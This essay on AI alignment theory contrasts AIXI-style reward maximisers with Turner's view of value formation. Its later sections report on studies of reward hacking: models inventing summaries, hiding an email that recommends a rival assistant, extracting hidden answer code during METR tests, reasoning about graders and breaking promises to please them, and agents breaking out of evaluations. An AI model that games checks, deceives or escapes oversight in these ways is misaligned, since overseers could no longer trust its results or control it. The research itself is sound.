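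The comparison is fair up to a point, but researchers could check a vision system against thousands of labelled pictures, and a wrong label did them no harm. Another critic asked how anyone would find out, before relying on it, whether value formation is as robust as Turner needs. One reader proposed training a million AIs with slightly different rewards, for bananas and chairs as well as diamonds, and studying what each came to value. The same reader noted that the AIs that appeared to have the right values might only be better liars.

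When predicting how an AI's values would relate to its training, Pope first gave 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else. He later added a note to his 2022 essay saying he had moved much of that weight to results from machine learning.

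## When does an idealised model keep the part of a problem that matters?

bmk defended AIXItl by saying that its unrealistic features aren't the ones that make alignment hard. One way to check this is to relax a single assumption and see whether a given difficulty remains. Wireheading, ontology identification and the anvil problem depend on different assumptions, so the defence works better for some of them than for others.

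### Chess without limits

*Unbounded analysis*, an entry in the same online encyclopedia as Yudkowsky's article on AIXI, uses the history of chess to argue for first studying a problem as if computing power were unlimited. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside it. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position dictates the next move.

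In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfect chess by searching every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Shannon understood what kind of work playing chess involves, which Poe had not. According to the entry, alignment is still at Poe's stage, because nobody can write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer.

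Another advantage of a fully specified model is that its supporters can't dismiss an unwelcome implication by saying they meant something else. AIXI's supporters couldn't give that reply when critics pointed out that the agent would try to seize its own reward channel.

The entry distinguishes unlimited computing power from other departures from reality, such as an agent that is sealed off from its environment. It also describes two mistakes in this kind of work, and a paper that was easy to write is a warning sign of either. The first is to assume away the confusing part of the problem. For example, the question of how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals becomes trivial if the agent can simulate the successor exactly. But the agent must then be larger than its successor, so every generation would be weaker than the last. The second is to represent the confusing part with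 a symbol without explaining how to calculate it. For example, a researcher could add a term to AIXI's formula for "the expected utility of everything that damages the agent's hardware".

Chess is a favourable example because Poe and Shannon both knew exactly what counted as winning. The argument also proves less than it seems to, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. If a brain can be simulated, a simulation of someone who loves dogs is a program that values dogs, and we could run it with unlimited computing power. But researchers lack a program that is short enough to understand and lets them choose the goal.

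Turner challenged bmk on this point by asking what evidence there was that the problem had a compact solution in the AIXI framework. Shannon's solution to chess fits in a sentence, but there may not be a similar one for diamonds. If the only solutions are as complicated as a brain and its upbringing, researchers could work on the simplified problem for decades without learning that they had chosen the wrong simplification.

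### What complexity theory can ignore

bmk compared AIXItl to the idealised computers of complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Complexity theorists assume endless memory and ignore constant factors, although real computers have neither endless memory nor free constants.

Suppose one method of sorting n items takes n² steps and another takes 100 × n × log₂ n. Complexity theorists drop the 100 and call the second method faster.

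| Items to sort | Steps for the first method | Steps for the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | about 66,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 997,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 2,000,000,000 |

The simplification gives the wrong answer for 100 items but the right one for any list that is long enough, whatever the constant. We can prove this and estimate how long the list has to be. A commenter in the online discussion *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?* objects to such comparisons, arguing that complexity theory rests on proofs while alignment research rests on many assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

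The part of AIXI that makes predictions does have a theorem of this type, so the objection is only half right about AIXI. AIXI's programming language is arbitrary, but a program written in one language can run in another if a translator of fixed length is added in front of it. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, changing the language therefore changes the limit on its number of mistakes only by a constant, however long the sequence is.

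In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that no theorem of this kind can hold for AIXI's actions. For any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. They then choose a programming language in which this world's description is so short that AIXI gives it almost all the weight.

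Suppose AIXI gives this punishing world a weight of 99% and its usual mixture of hypotheses the remaining 1%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expected average reward from disobeying is then at most 0.01, because disobeying earns nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 in the others. AIXI will obey as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from obeying. It also can't learn that it is mistaken, because the punishing world predicts the same percepts as the usual mixture until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

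In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong language, AIXI could get only every third bit right, while an agent that tossed a coin would get half. Such a language doesn't have to be very different from a normal one by the usual measure. With the numbers above, running a normal program in the bad language takes only about 7 extra bits.

Leike and Hutter's results undermine most of the claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but he and Leike later proved that every policy is, including doing nothing, because for any policy some computable environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on the programming language used to describe environments, and in some languages an agent that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score. Leike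 and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of language.

AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. In environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that plans far enough ahead can still approach the best possible behaviour, provided its hypotheses are limited to such environments. Extra exploration would also let the agent overcome a bad prior in the long run, but the agent would sometimes have to try things it believed were very likely to be disastrous.

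The result also makes it too easy to say that people fit the model. If an agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy there is a language in which AIXI would follow that policy exactly. This is true of every person's policy, even if we fix the rewards in advance. So anyone who claims that people are like AIXI has to say which language they mean and why it is a natural one.

Even whether AIXI wireheads depends on the programming language used to define its prior. If the dogmatic policy were to make diamonds and leave the reward hardware alone, AIXI would follow it because it would expect to lose reward by deviating. But a designer who could write down that policy could run it directly and would no longer need AIXI.

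### Which simplifications can be undone?

Philosophers of science have long argued about when an idealisation is harmless. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg looked back over thirty years of their work and found little sign that they were approaching agreement.

Ernan McMullin gave an influential answer in 1985, writing about methods that go back to Galileo. He thought that if physicists can remove a model's simplifications step by step and the predictions improve, the original model must have captured something true. For example, a textbook pendulum has no friction and makes only tiny swings. With a one-metre string, it takes about 2.01 seconds to swing back and forth. If it swings 20 degrees to each side, a standard correction makes this time about 0.8% longer, and physicists can add further corrections for air resistance and the weight of the string.

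The same textbook pendulum never stops swinging, but any friction, however small, would eventually stop it. Ignoring friction is therefore harmless for calculating how long a swing takes, but not for predicting whether the pendulum will stop. Whether an idealisation is harmless depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, so bmk and Turner could both be right about AIXItl if they had different conclusions in mind.

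In a commentary on McMullin's essay, Bakshi quotes McMullin's distinction between two forms of idealisation. Construct idealisation simplifies the model, whereas causal idealisation simplifies the physical situation, as when Galileo rolled balls down a smooth slope to reduce friction. Galileo could compare his theory with something close to the ideal case, but researchers can't do this with AIXI because the programs they can run are nowhere near it.

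Weisberg adds two more kinds of idealisation to McMullin's. A minimalist model includes only the few factors that produce the phenomenon, and scientists don't intend to add the rest later. They may also use several incompatible models of the same thing, each for a different purpose. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that each of these kinds needs its own justification.

AIXI's defenders have used more than one of these justifications. Yudkowsky's comparison with a perfect rolling sphere suggests that researchers will add the missing details later, as physicists do. That defence requires some reason to think they can. bmk's reply to Turner sounds more like the defence of a minimalist model, which requires the evidence Turner asked for, that the missing details are inessential.

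Restoring the details is often harder than it was for the pendulum. *Deidealization*, a paper mostly about formal models in economics, disputes the common picture of scientists reversing each distortion as their field advances. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues that idealisations can help to explain things even when they aren't harmless in McMullin's sense. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers have set the standard too high, and that physicists can justify a model with checks that fall well short of making it fully realistic. These papers make it unreasonable to demand that someone turn AIXI into a realistic agent before anyone learns from it, which is a much larger demand than relaxing one assumption at a time.

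### Three difficulties

The table applies this test to three difficulties. In the row for ontology identification, we assume that the designers want diamonds, because ordinary AIXI pursues only its reward.

| Difficulty | If computing power is limited | If the goal is about the world, not reward | If the agent is part of its world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Remains for capable agents | Mostly disappears | Remains |
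| Ontology identification | May become easier | Arises here | Remains |
| The anvil problem | Remains for AIXItl | Remains | Becomes easier |

Limiting an agent's computing power doesn't prevent wireheading. AIXItl, whose computation is bounded, still tries to maximise a number on its input tape. The only reason MC-AIXI-CTW, the small program that learned noughts and crosses, can't take control of its reward is that its actions are limited to moves in a game. Making the agent part of its world doesn't prevent wireheading either. Ring and Orseau's agent, which the environment could rewrite, still fixed its reward at the maximum and then concentrated on survival.

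Changing the goal makes a difference, as Hibbard's agent with the three switches showed. But we can also relax the assumption that the agent plans to get reward. In the learning rule that explains the dopamine recordings, a reward changes the learner and doesn't have to be something the learner wants. An agent trained this way might wirehead if it came to value the reward itself, but the definition doesn't require it to. So although AIXI is good evidence about agents that plan to maximise a signal, it is much weaker evidence about agents that have only learned from one.

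Ontology identification assumes that the designers have to write the goal in fixed terms, such as AIXI-atomic's 6s with four bonds, before they know what the agent's model of the world will look like. AIXI's definition doesn't include this assumption. If the goal instead developed along with the model, as the child's love of dogs did, there would be no finished model to search.

Turner is therefore right that the search comes from the framing. The designers would still have the separate problem of predicting which goal the training would produce.

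Limited computing power might also make ontology identification easier. One commenter objected that AIXI relies on infinite computing power to separate the structure in its data from the noise. Suppose a world contains 20 objects, each with 10 possible states. The whole world then has 10²⁰ possible states, far too many to list. An agent that stores each object separately only has to track 20 × 10 = 200 possibilities, plus whatever rules connect the objects. A creature with a small brain has to divide the world into things like dogs and tables. AIXI doesn't need to, so assuming unlimited computing power may remove one of the pressures that make human concepts easy to find.

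This argument is speculative. A machine with limited memory might divide the world into objects that no person would recognise, and its designers would still have to interpret its labels. But the argument is the best reason I know to doubt bmk's claim that computing power is irrelevant here. More research on artificial networks could also settle whether it is right, whereas nobody can inspect AIXI's concepts.

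### Putting the agent in its world

The anvil problem depends on AIXI's position outside its environment, and several researchers have tried to relax exactly that assumption.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor found a way for AIXI to appear in its own hypotheses, by giving the agent and the hypotheses access to the same "reflective oracle". An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, such as whether a program has more than a 50% chance of outputting 1.

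Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then does the opposite. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so any fixed answer is wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program's chance of outputting 1 is then exactly 50%, a borderline case in which the rules allow either answer. Reflective AIXI can therefore consider worlds that contain agents just like itself.

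Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think highly of this approach. They point out that a real program could approximate such an oracle by making better and better guesses. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023, is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and uses predictions of its own later behaviour to judge what will follow. In an older and more radical proposal by Orseau and Ring, the agent is just bits on the environment's tape, and the environment can change them like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this proposal seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with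 so few assumptions reveals much about intelligence.

In a simpler variant of AIXI, called "joint AIXI", the agent predicts its own actions with the same programs that it uses to predict its percepts. Oddly, this makes it treat its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent takes an umbrella with probability 0.9 and it always rains. Under the second, the agent takes one with probability 0.1 and it never rains. If joint AIXI takes the umbrella, the hypotheses' weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so its estimate of the chance of rain rises from 50% to 90%. Ordinary AIXI doesn't update on its own choices in this way.

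Wyeth and Hutter then put joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its reward equals that output. A person would notice this rule almost immediately, but Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on it.

The proof lets an adversary choose the agent's actions, in sequences that no computer could generate. Joint AIXI might never take such actions if it chose for itself. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments, so they haven't shown that an agent of this kind must fail.

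Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols so that they add up to one. They can add up to less because some of its programs stop producing output. If the only two possible symbols get 0.6 and 0.2, for example, dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.75 and 0.25. With this correction at every step, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions an adversary chooses. Whether this also works in environments with an element of chance is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

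*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) builds a much larger theory around the same idea. In it, each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among its hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when there are two such agents. If the first agent adds the second's behaviour to its list of hypotheses, its own best behaviour may change. The second agent must then update its own list, which may change its behaviour too, and so on forever. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictor avoids this loop and can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor.

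Their agents also behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will always refuse, because refusing earns more points whatever the other does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice will compare 3 points with 1 and cooperate. If it thinks the choices will match with probability q, it expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from refusing, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

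The boundary between AIXI and its world matters beyond the anvil problem, because it can change what an agent does whenever similar agents are around. In principle, an agent that predicts its own actions could also come to expect a drug or an injury to change them, but it would need evidence, such as seeing what happens to other agents.

None of this changes how the agent gets its values. In reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI, joint AIXI and the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each percept still includes a reward, and the agent still tries to get as much reward as possible. Understanding its own hardware better might even make such an agent better at seizing the reward. Wyeth and Hutter's other 2025 paper widens AIXI's choice of goals, but its agent stands outside its world and still has goals only about its own history. Work on self-knowledge and work on goals have progressed mostly separately,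 which is further evidence that these are separate problems.

### The case for continuing

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has the most developed plan for continuing with formal models. She starts from AIXI but treats it as a simplistic first model of an ideal agent. In her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, she aims to replace its unrealistic assumptions with better ones until there is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

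One of her criticisms of AIXI is that its goal depends only on what it observes. She notes that an agent could care about something it never sees, such as how many people suffer from malaria, and that people arguably do. So she agrees with Turner that the model leaves out something people do, but takes this as a reason to extend the mathematics.

Kosoy makes a similar complaint about AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses. AIXI looks for the simplest program that predicts its percepts. Physicists look for simple laws about particles or fields, and those laws would become very complicated if rewritten as a theory of the coloured dots on someone's retina. Kosoy has worked on an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses are about the world itself and the agent has no privileged position in it. She uses it as the basis for a proposed AI that would identify its user and learn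 what that user values. Unlike the embedded versions of AIXI, this proposal changes how the agent gets its values, but Kosoy describes it as hypothetical.

Another part of the programme looks for guarantees that a learner will do well in any environment of a certain type. AIXI has no such guarantee, and they are hard to get. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a secret password of 20 binary digits. The environment is easy to describe and nothing in it can do permanent harm. But there are about a million possible passwords, so any agent will need about half a million attempts on average. A useful guarantee has to allow for cases like this without becoming so weak that foolish agents meet it too.

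Kosoy argues that alignment requires understanding intelligent agents in general. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that we don't understand, it will probably be too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect, it will probably be misaligned, because alignment is a small target that designers are unlikely to hit by accident.

Both halves of Kosoy's argument are open to question. An AI might be useful for protection without having every aspect of agency, and Turner disputes that the target is so small. People build and rely on many things before they have a general theory of them. The argument is more persuasive for a system that nobody could correct after a mistake, because its designers would need to know in advance what it would do.

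Her work also illustrates one benefit that *Unbounded analysis* claims for precise models. She had conjectured that an agent's behaviour could, under certain conditions, almost completely determine its utility function. A reader imagined an AI that plays Go and assigns a slightly different value to a strange position it would never reach. Its winning strategy would stay the same, so its behaviour couldn't reveal the difference. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was obviously false and suggested ways to repair it, which settled the matter more quickly than disputes about whether people "fit" AIXI usually end.

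Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. She said that most of the work remained. One reader thought AIXI-based safety research was overrated compared with plans to have AI systems do alignment research. Another had asked what those automated researchers would work on, and suggested Kosoy's open problems.

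## Do AI systems trained today form goals as AIXI would, or as people do?

Turner predicted in 2022 that the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities would form their values much as people do within a lifetime, rather than as AIXItl would. The evidence so far partly supports him. Developers train a language model to predict text and then use rewards to change what it tends to do, without writing a goal into it. But some models have also learned to reason about how they will be scored and to act on their conclusions, which looks more like AIXI than Turner expected. Nobody has shown that any of these models pursues reward for its own sake.

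### A predictor with planning on top

The best case for a resemblance to AIXI is that training a large enough predictor on enough data approximates the way AIXI predicts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter and Legg, argue this in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next. Training penalises it by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next word. The penalty is 1 bit if p is 1/2, and 2 bits if p is 1/4. The total penalty is also the length to which the model could compress the text, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Solomonoff's method, which AIXI uses, is the theoretical limit of this kind of compression.

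Coin tosses make the link to Bayes' rule easier to see. Suppose the training data are unlabelled sequences of tosses, half from two-headed coins and half from fair ones. A two-headed coin always starts with three heads, and a fair coin does so one time in eight, so after three heads the probability that the coin is two-headed is 8/9. The probability that the next toss is heads is then 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or about 94%. Predicting this probability also gives the lowest average penalty, so a network trained on enough sequences should approach it, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network. If the sequences came from randomly written computer programs instead of coins, Solomonoff's predictions would have the lowest average penalty.

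AIXI plans as well as predicts. Genewein and colleagues suggest adding search and planning on top of the predictor, and cite theoretical work, including Self-AIXI, in which an agent does most of what AIXI does through prediction. They think this gives some reason to expect current methods to achieve a lot.

They acknowledge a gap between this theory and practice. The crude algorithms that approach AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement. They concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning. They say it is an open question whether models trained with rewards learn to plan as the theory prescribes, and they call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

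Even if the argument is right, it is about ability, not goals. AIXI's formula includes its goal, but a text predictor has no reward to maximise, and it will continue a swindler's letter as readily as an honest person's. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a training method rather than the finished model. Turner's claim is about what one such method produces.

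### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defined a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. AIXI fits this definition. Turner argued that systems trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) mostly would not.

He imagines a trainer pressing a button to reward an AI for putting rubbish in a bin. The press changes the network so that whatever it was just computing becomes more likely in similar situations. If it was computing something about rubbish, the press strengthens that. The AI might later work out that the button causes these changes, but it has never acted to get them, so knowing this gives it no reason to seize the button.

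In policy gradient methods, a common family, the average push that training gives an action equals the probability of choosing it times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If pressing the button itself would bring a reward of 100 but the AI hardly ever tries it, the average push toward pressing it is small.

| Action | Chance of choosing it | Reward | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
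| Bin the rubbish | about 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Do nothing | about 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Press the button | 0.000001 | 100 | +0.0001 |

Training pushes the AI about 2,500 times harder towards binning rubbish than towards pressing the button, although the button gives a reward of 100 and binning rubbish gives a reward of 1. AIXI would compare these rewards and press the button as soon as it understood what the button did.

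Training still pushes the learner towards the button, so a learner that kept experimenting for long enough would find it. Textbook theorems guarantee this for some algorithms, but Turner replied that they require the learner to keep trying everything, which would kill a real agent. He advised keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, an AI that cares about rubbish should see that pressing the button would make it care about something else, and refuse to press it.

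Turner argued that training selects equally for everything that always comes with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for seeking reward. Turner was answering the common objection that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward.

He also conceded that most people, if offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, would probably take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. So he doesn't claim that people care only about things outside themselves.

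Turner later added a note that the essay, despite its broader title, covers only policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement depends partly on which algorithms matter. A program that learns to predict reward and searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward is much closer to AIXI than the AI in the table is, and some of the strongest game-playing programs work that way.

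A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that cheat to get it, before it receives its first reward. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. This is a difficulty for Turner's argument that a learner would acquire other values before it knew what reward was, as children do. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case, and he has since said that he finds reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

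### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring highly in a way that nobody intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could do this. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer has the right format, so the model can score highly by inventing the missing summary. In another, the model sorts a user's email, and a colleague's message recommends a better email assistant. The paper measures how much more often the model hid this message than a similar one about an assistant for a different program.

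They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with rewards, and the second cheated more often, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rise of 170% could mean going from 10% of cases to 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Much of the reward training used coding problems, so this difference fits Turner's view that reward strengthens particular habits in particular contexts. It fits less well with the idea that training produced an agent that simply wanted high scores, because such an agent should have cheated wherever it could.

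Part of the increase occurred because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

If a model already has values that oppose cheating, Turner's account gives some reason to hope it will act to preserve them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested something close to this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They trained versions of it to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded them for breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. Without the constitution training, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps.

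Even the delay had little to do with the constitution's rule against harm. It was about as long in a model trained on the constitution without that rule.

The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did so for only 34%. The experiments on beef and the moral standing of cows suggested that people also adjust their beliefs to suit what they are already doing. But these AI models were too small for the results to be much evidence about an AI that understands its own training and plans to preserve its values, which is what Turner had in mind.

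In the second experiment, rewarding cheating on programming tasks raised the ordinary model's rate of cheating on one set of new tasks from 3% to 38%. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on those tasks. But they still cheated less than the ordinary model on a quite different kind of task, written questions whose prompts revealed how to fool the grader.

Cheating is now common enough to spoil measurements of what the best models can do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

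| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything near 270 hours. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

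This sort of cheating has had consequences outside tests. In 2026, agents from more than one developer broke out of their evaluations and attacked real systems.

METR was testing the model, not training it, so a successful cheat did not strengthen anything in the network. The online essay *Two notions of a goal* describes this as a difference between such systems and people, who keep learning from rewards as they act. Once a model's training has stopped, cheating can be a habit left over from training, or the model might be pursuing a score that it imagines someone is keeping, and the cheating looks the same in both cases.

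### Models that reason about their graders

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) counted how often o3, a model released in 2025, reasoned in writing about scoring or oversight that the task hadn't mentioned. They followed it through a stage of training in which OpenAI rewarded it for solving hard problems and had not yet given it any safety training.

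The model's remarks about oversight became more common as training went on, in tests of both ability and behaviour. On the alignment tests, the narrower category of remarks that it was probably in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in at least one test the length stayed roughly constant while the remarks about oversight multiplied. The model also searched its files more often for a grading program. It rarely succeeded in cheating during this part of its training, so the habit apparently didn't depend on rewards from successful cheating. Thinking about what the grader wants is often a good way to do well without cheating.

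Safety training had uneven effects. On an impossible programming task, reasoning of this kind fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

A model's statements about its grader may have little to do with why it acts as it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about the grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The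 documents described these preferences but not how any AI behaved, so the models couldn't simply imitate an example.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this experiment with an early and a late version of o3 from the same stage of training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
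|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise nearly that often before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep the promise, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also used matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, on which a model has no obvious reason to side with anyone. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to follow the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership grew on average during training. Its choices between two parties other than the grader changed little. To check their method, they trained three versions of another model, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each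 version had been trained to please.

This is the strongest evidence that reward training can produce something like AIXI's attention to its reward. It applies to coding tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and the effect varied by task. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side.

### Is it reward that they want?

A student who studies only what will be on the exam is responding to marks, but may do so to get into medical school, out of habit after years of exams, or because they think studying means passing exams. A student with any of these motives may have no interest in breaking into the school office to change the recorded mark. In the student's place, with marks as its reward, AIXI would do that first if it could get away with it, because its only goal is a high mark.

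Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these motives. They acknowledge that their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 usually gave up finishing the task, which resembles the choice in Turner's definition. But it may have taken the grader's preferences only as a guide to what it was supposed to do, and it never had the chance to get the reward without doing what the grader wanted.

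Asking the models doesn't settle the question either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any question involving reward by speculating at length about the question's real purpose. It considered what its questioners wanted it to think they wanted, and so on, until its reasoning was open to nearly any interpretation.

A few experiments have given a model the chance to change the register. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that began with mild, easily discovered kinds of gaming, such as flattery, and moved on to more serious ones. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. The models rewrote it in far fewer than 1% of trials. Turner takes this as evidence for his view, and the result is hard to explain if reward was the models' main goal and they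 understood what the code did. But these models were older and had much less reward training than o3 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Turner has since said what would change his mind. A system would have to be trained with ordinary rewards, without instructions or examples that told it to pursue reward. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself and, in many kinds of situation, choose higher reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time. No system in the studies above comes close to meeting all of these conditions. A sceptic could fairly reply that the conditions are demanding, and that a model that lies whenever it predicts that lying will score well is a serious problem whatever its underlying goal.

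### Do language models have consistent preferences?

AIXI has one goal, which ranks every possible future. If a language model's choices fit a single utility function, that would be some evidence that training had given it a unified goal, whether or not that goal was reward.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving someone's life. They asked each question many times, with the outcomes in both orders, then gave each outcome a utility that could vary from one occasion to the next. If A's average utility is 1 point above B's, and the difference varies with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. They tested how well a single set of these utilities could reproduce all the choices.

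More capable models fitted this pattern better. They had fewer circular preferences, and they valued a gamble at close to the average of its possible results. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared by this method to value the lives of people from some countries much more than the lives of people from others.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models state can shift a great deal with small changes in presentation, including whether the model may decline to prefer either option. Their criticism matters most for the comparisons of human lives, because a slight leaning can look like a firm exchange rate when a nearly indifferent model has to choose. It is less damaging to the broader finding that larger models contradict themselves less within one format.

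All of this concerns answers to hypothetical questions, and agents can act differently from how they say they would. Consistency is also weak evidence that an agent resembles AIXI because, as Bales pointed out, many animals seem to be more consistent than people.

Khursheed and colleagues' constitution allows a different kind of test because it included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies. After training, the models almost always chose accordingly. Then rewarding them for harmful answers or for cheating often weakened the unrelated preference for American companies. People's goals can weaken like this, unlike AIXI's, but being paid to cheat at programming doesn't usually make a person less attached to their country.

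### Human concepts inside models

Ontology identification is the problem of finding something, such as diamonds, in a world model that nobody can read. Researchers can inspect the internals of a language model, which they can't do with AIXI.

A small example shows how this can work and how it can go wrong. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and tested whether it kept track of the board. The simplest method of reading its internal activity, which looks for a direction that separates black squares from white ones, did badly. The following year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the same method worked very well if they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead. The network represented the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move. Li and colleagues knew the rules of Othello but not how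 the network represented the game, which is the kind of ignorance the Arbital entry described.

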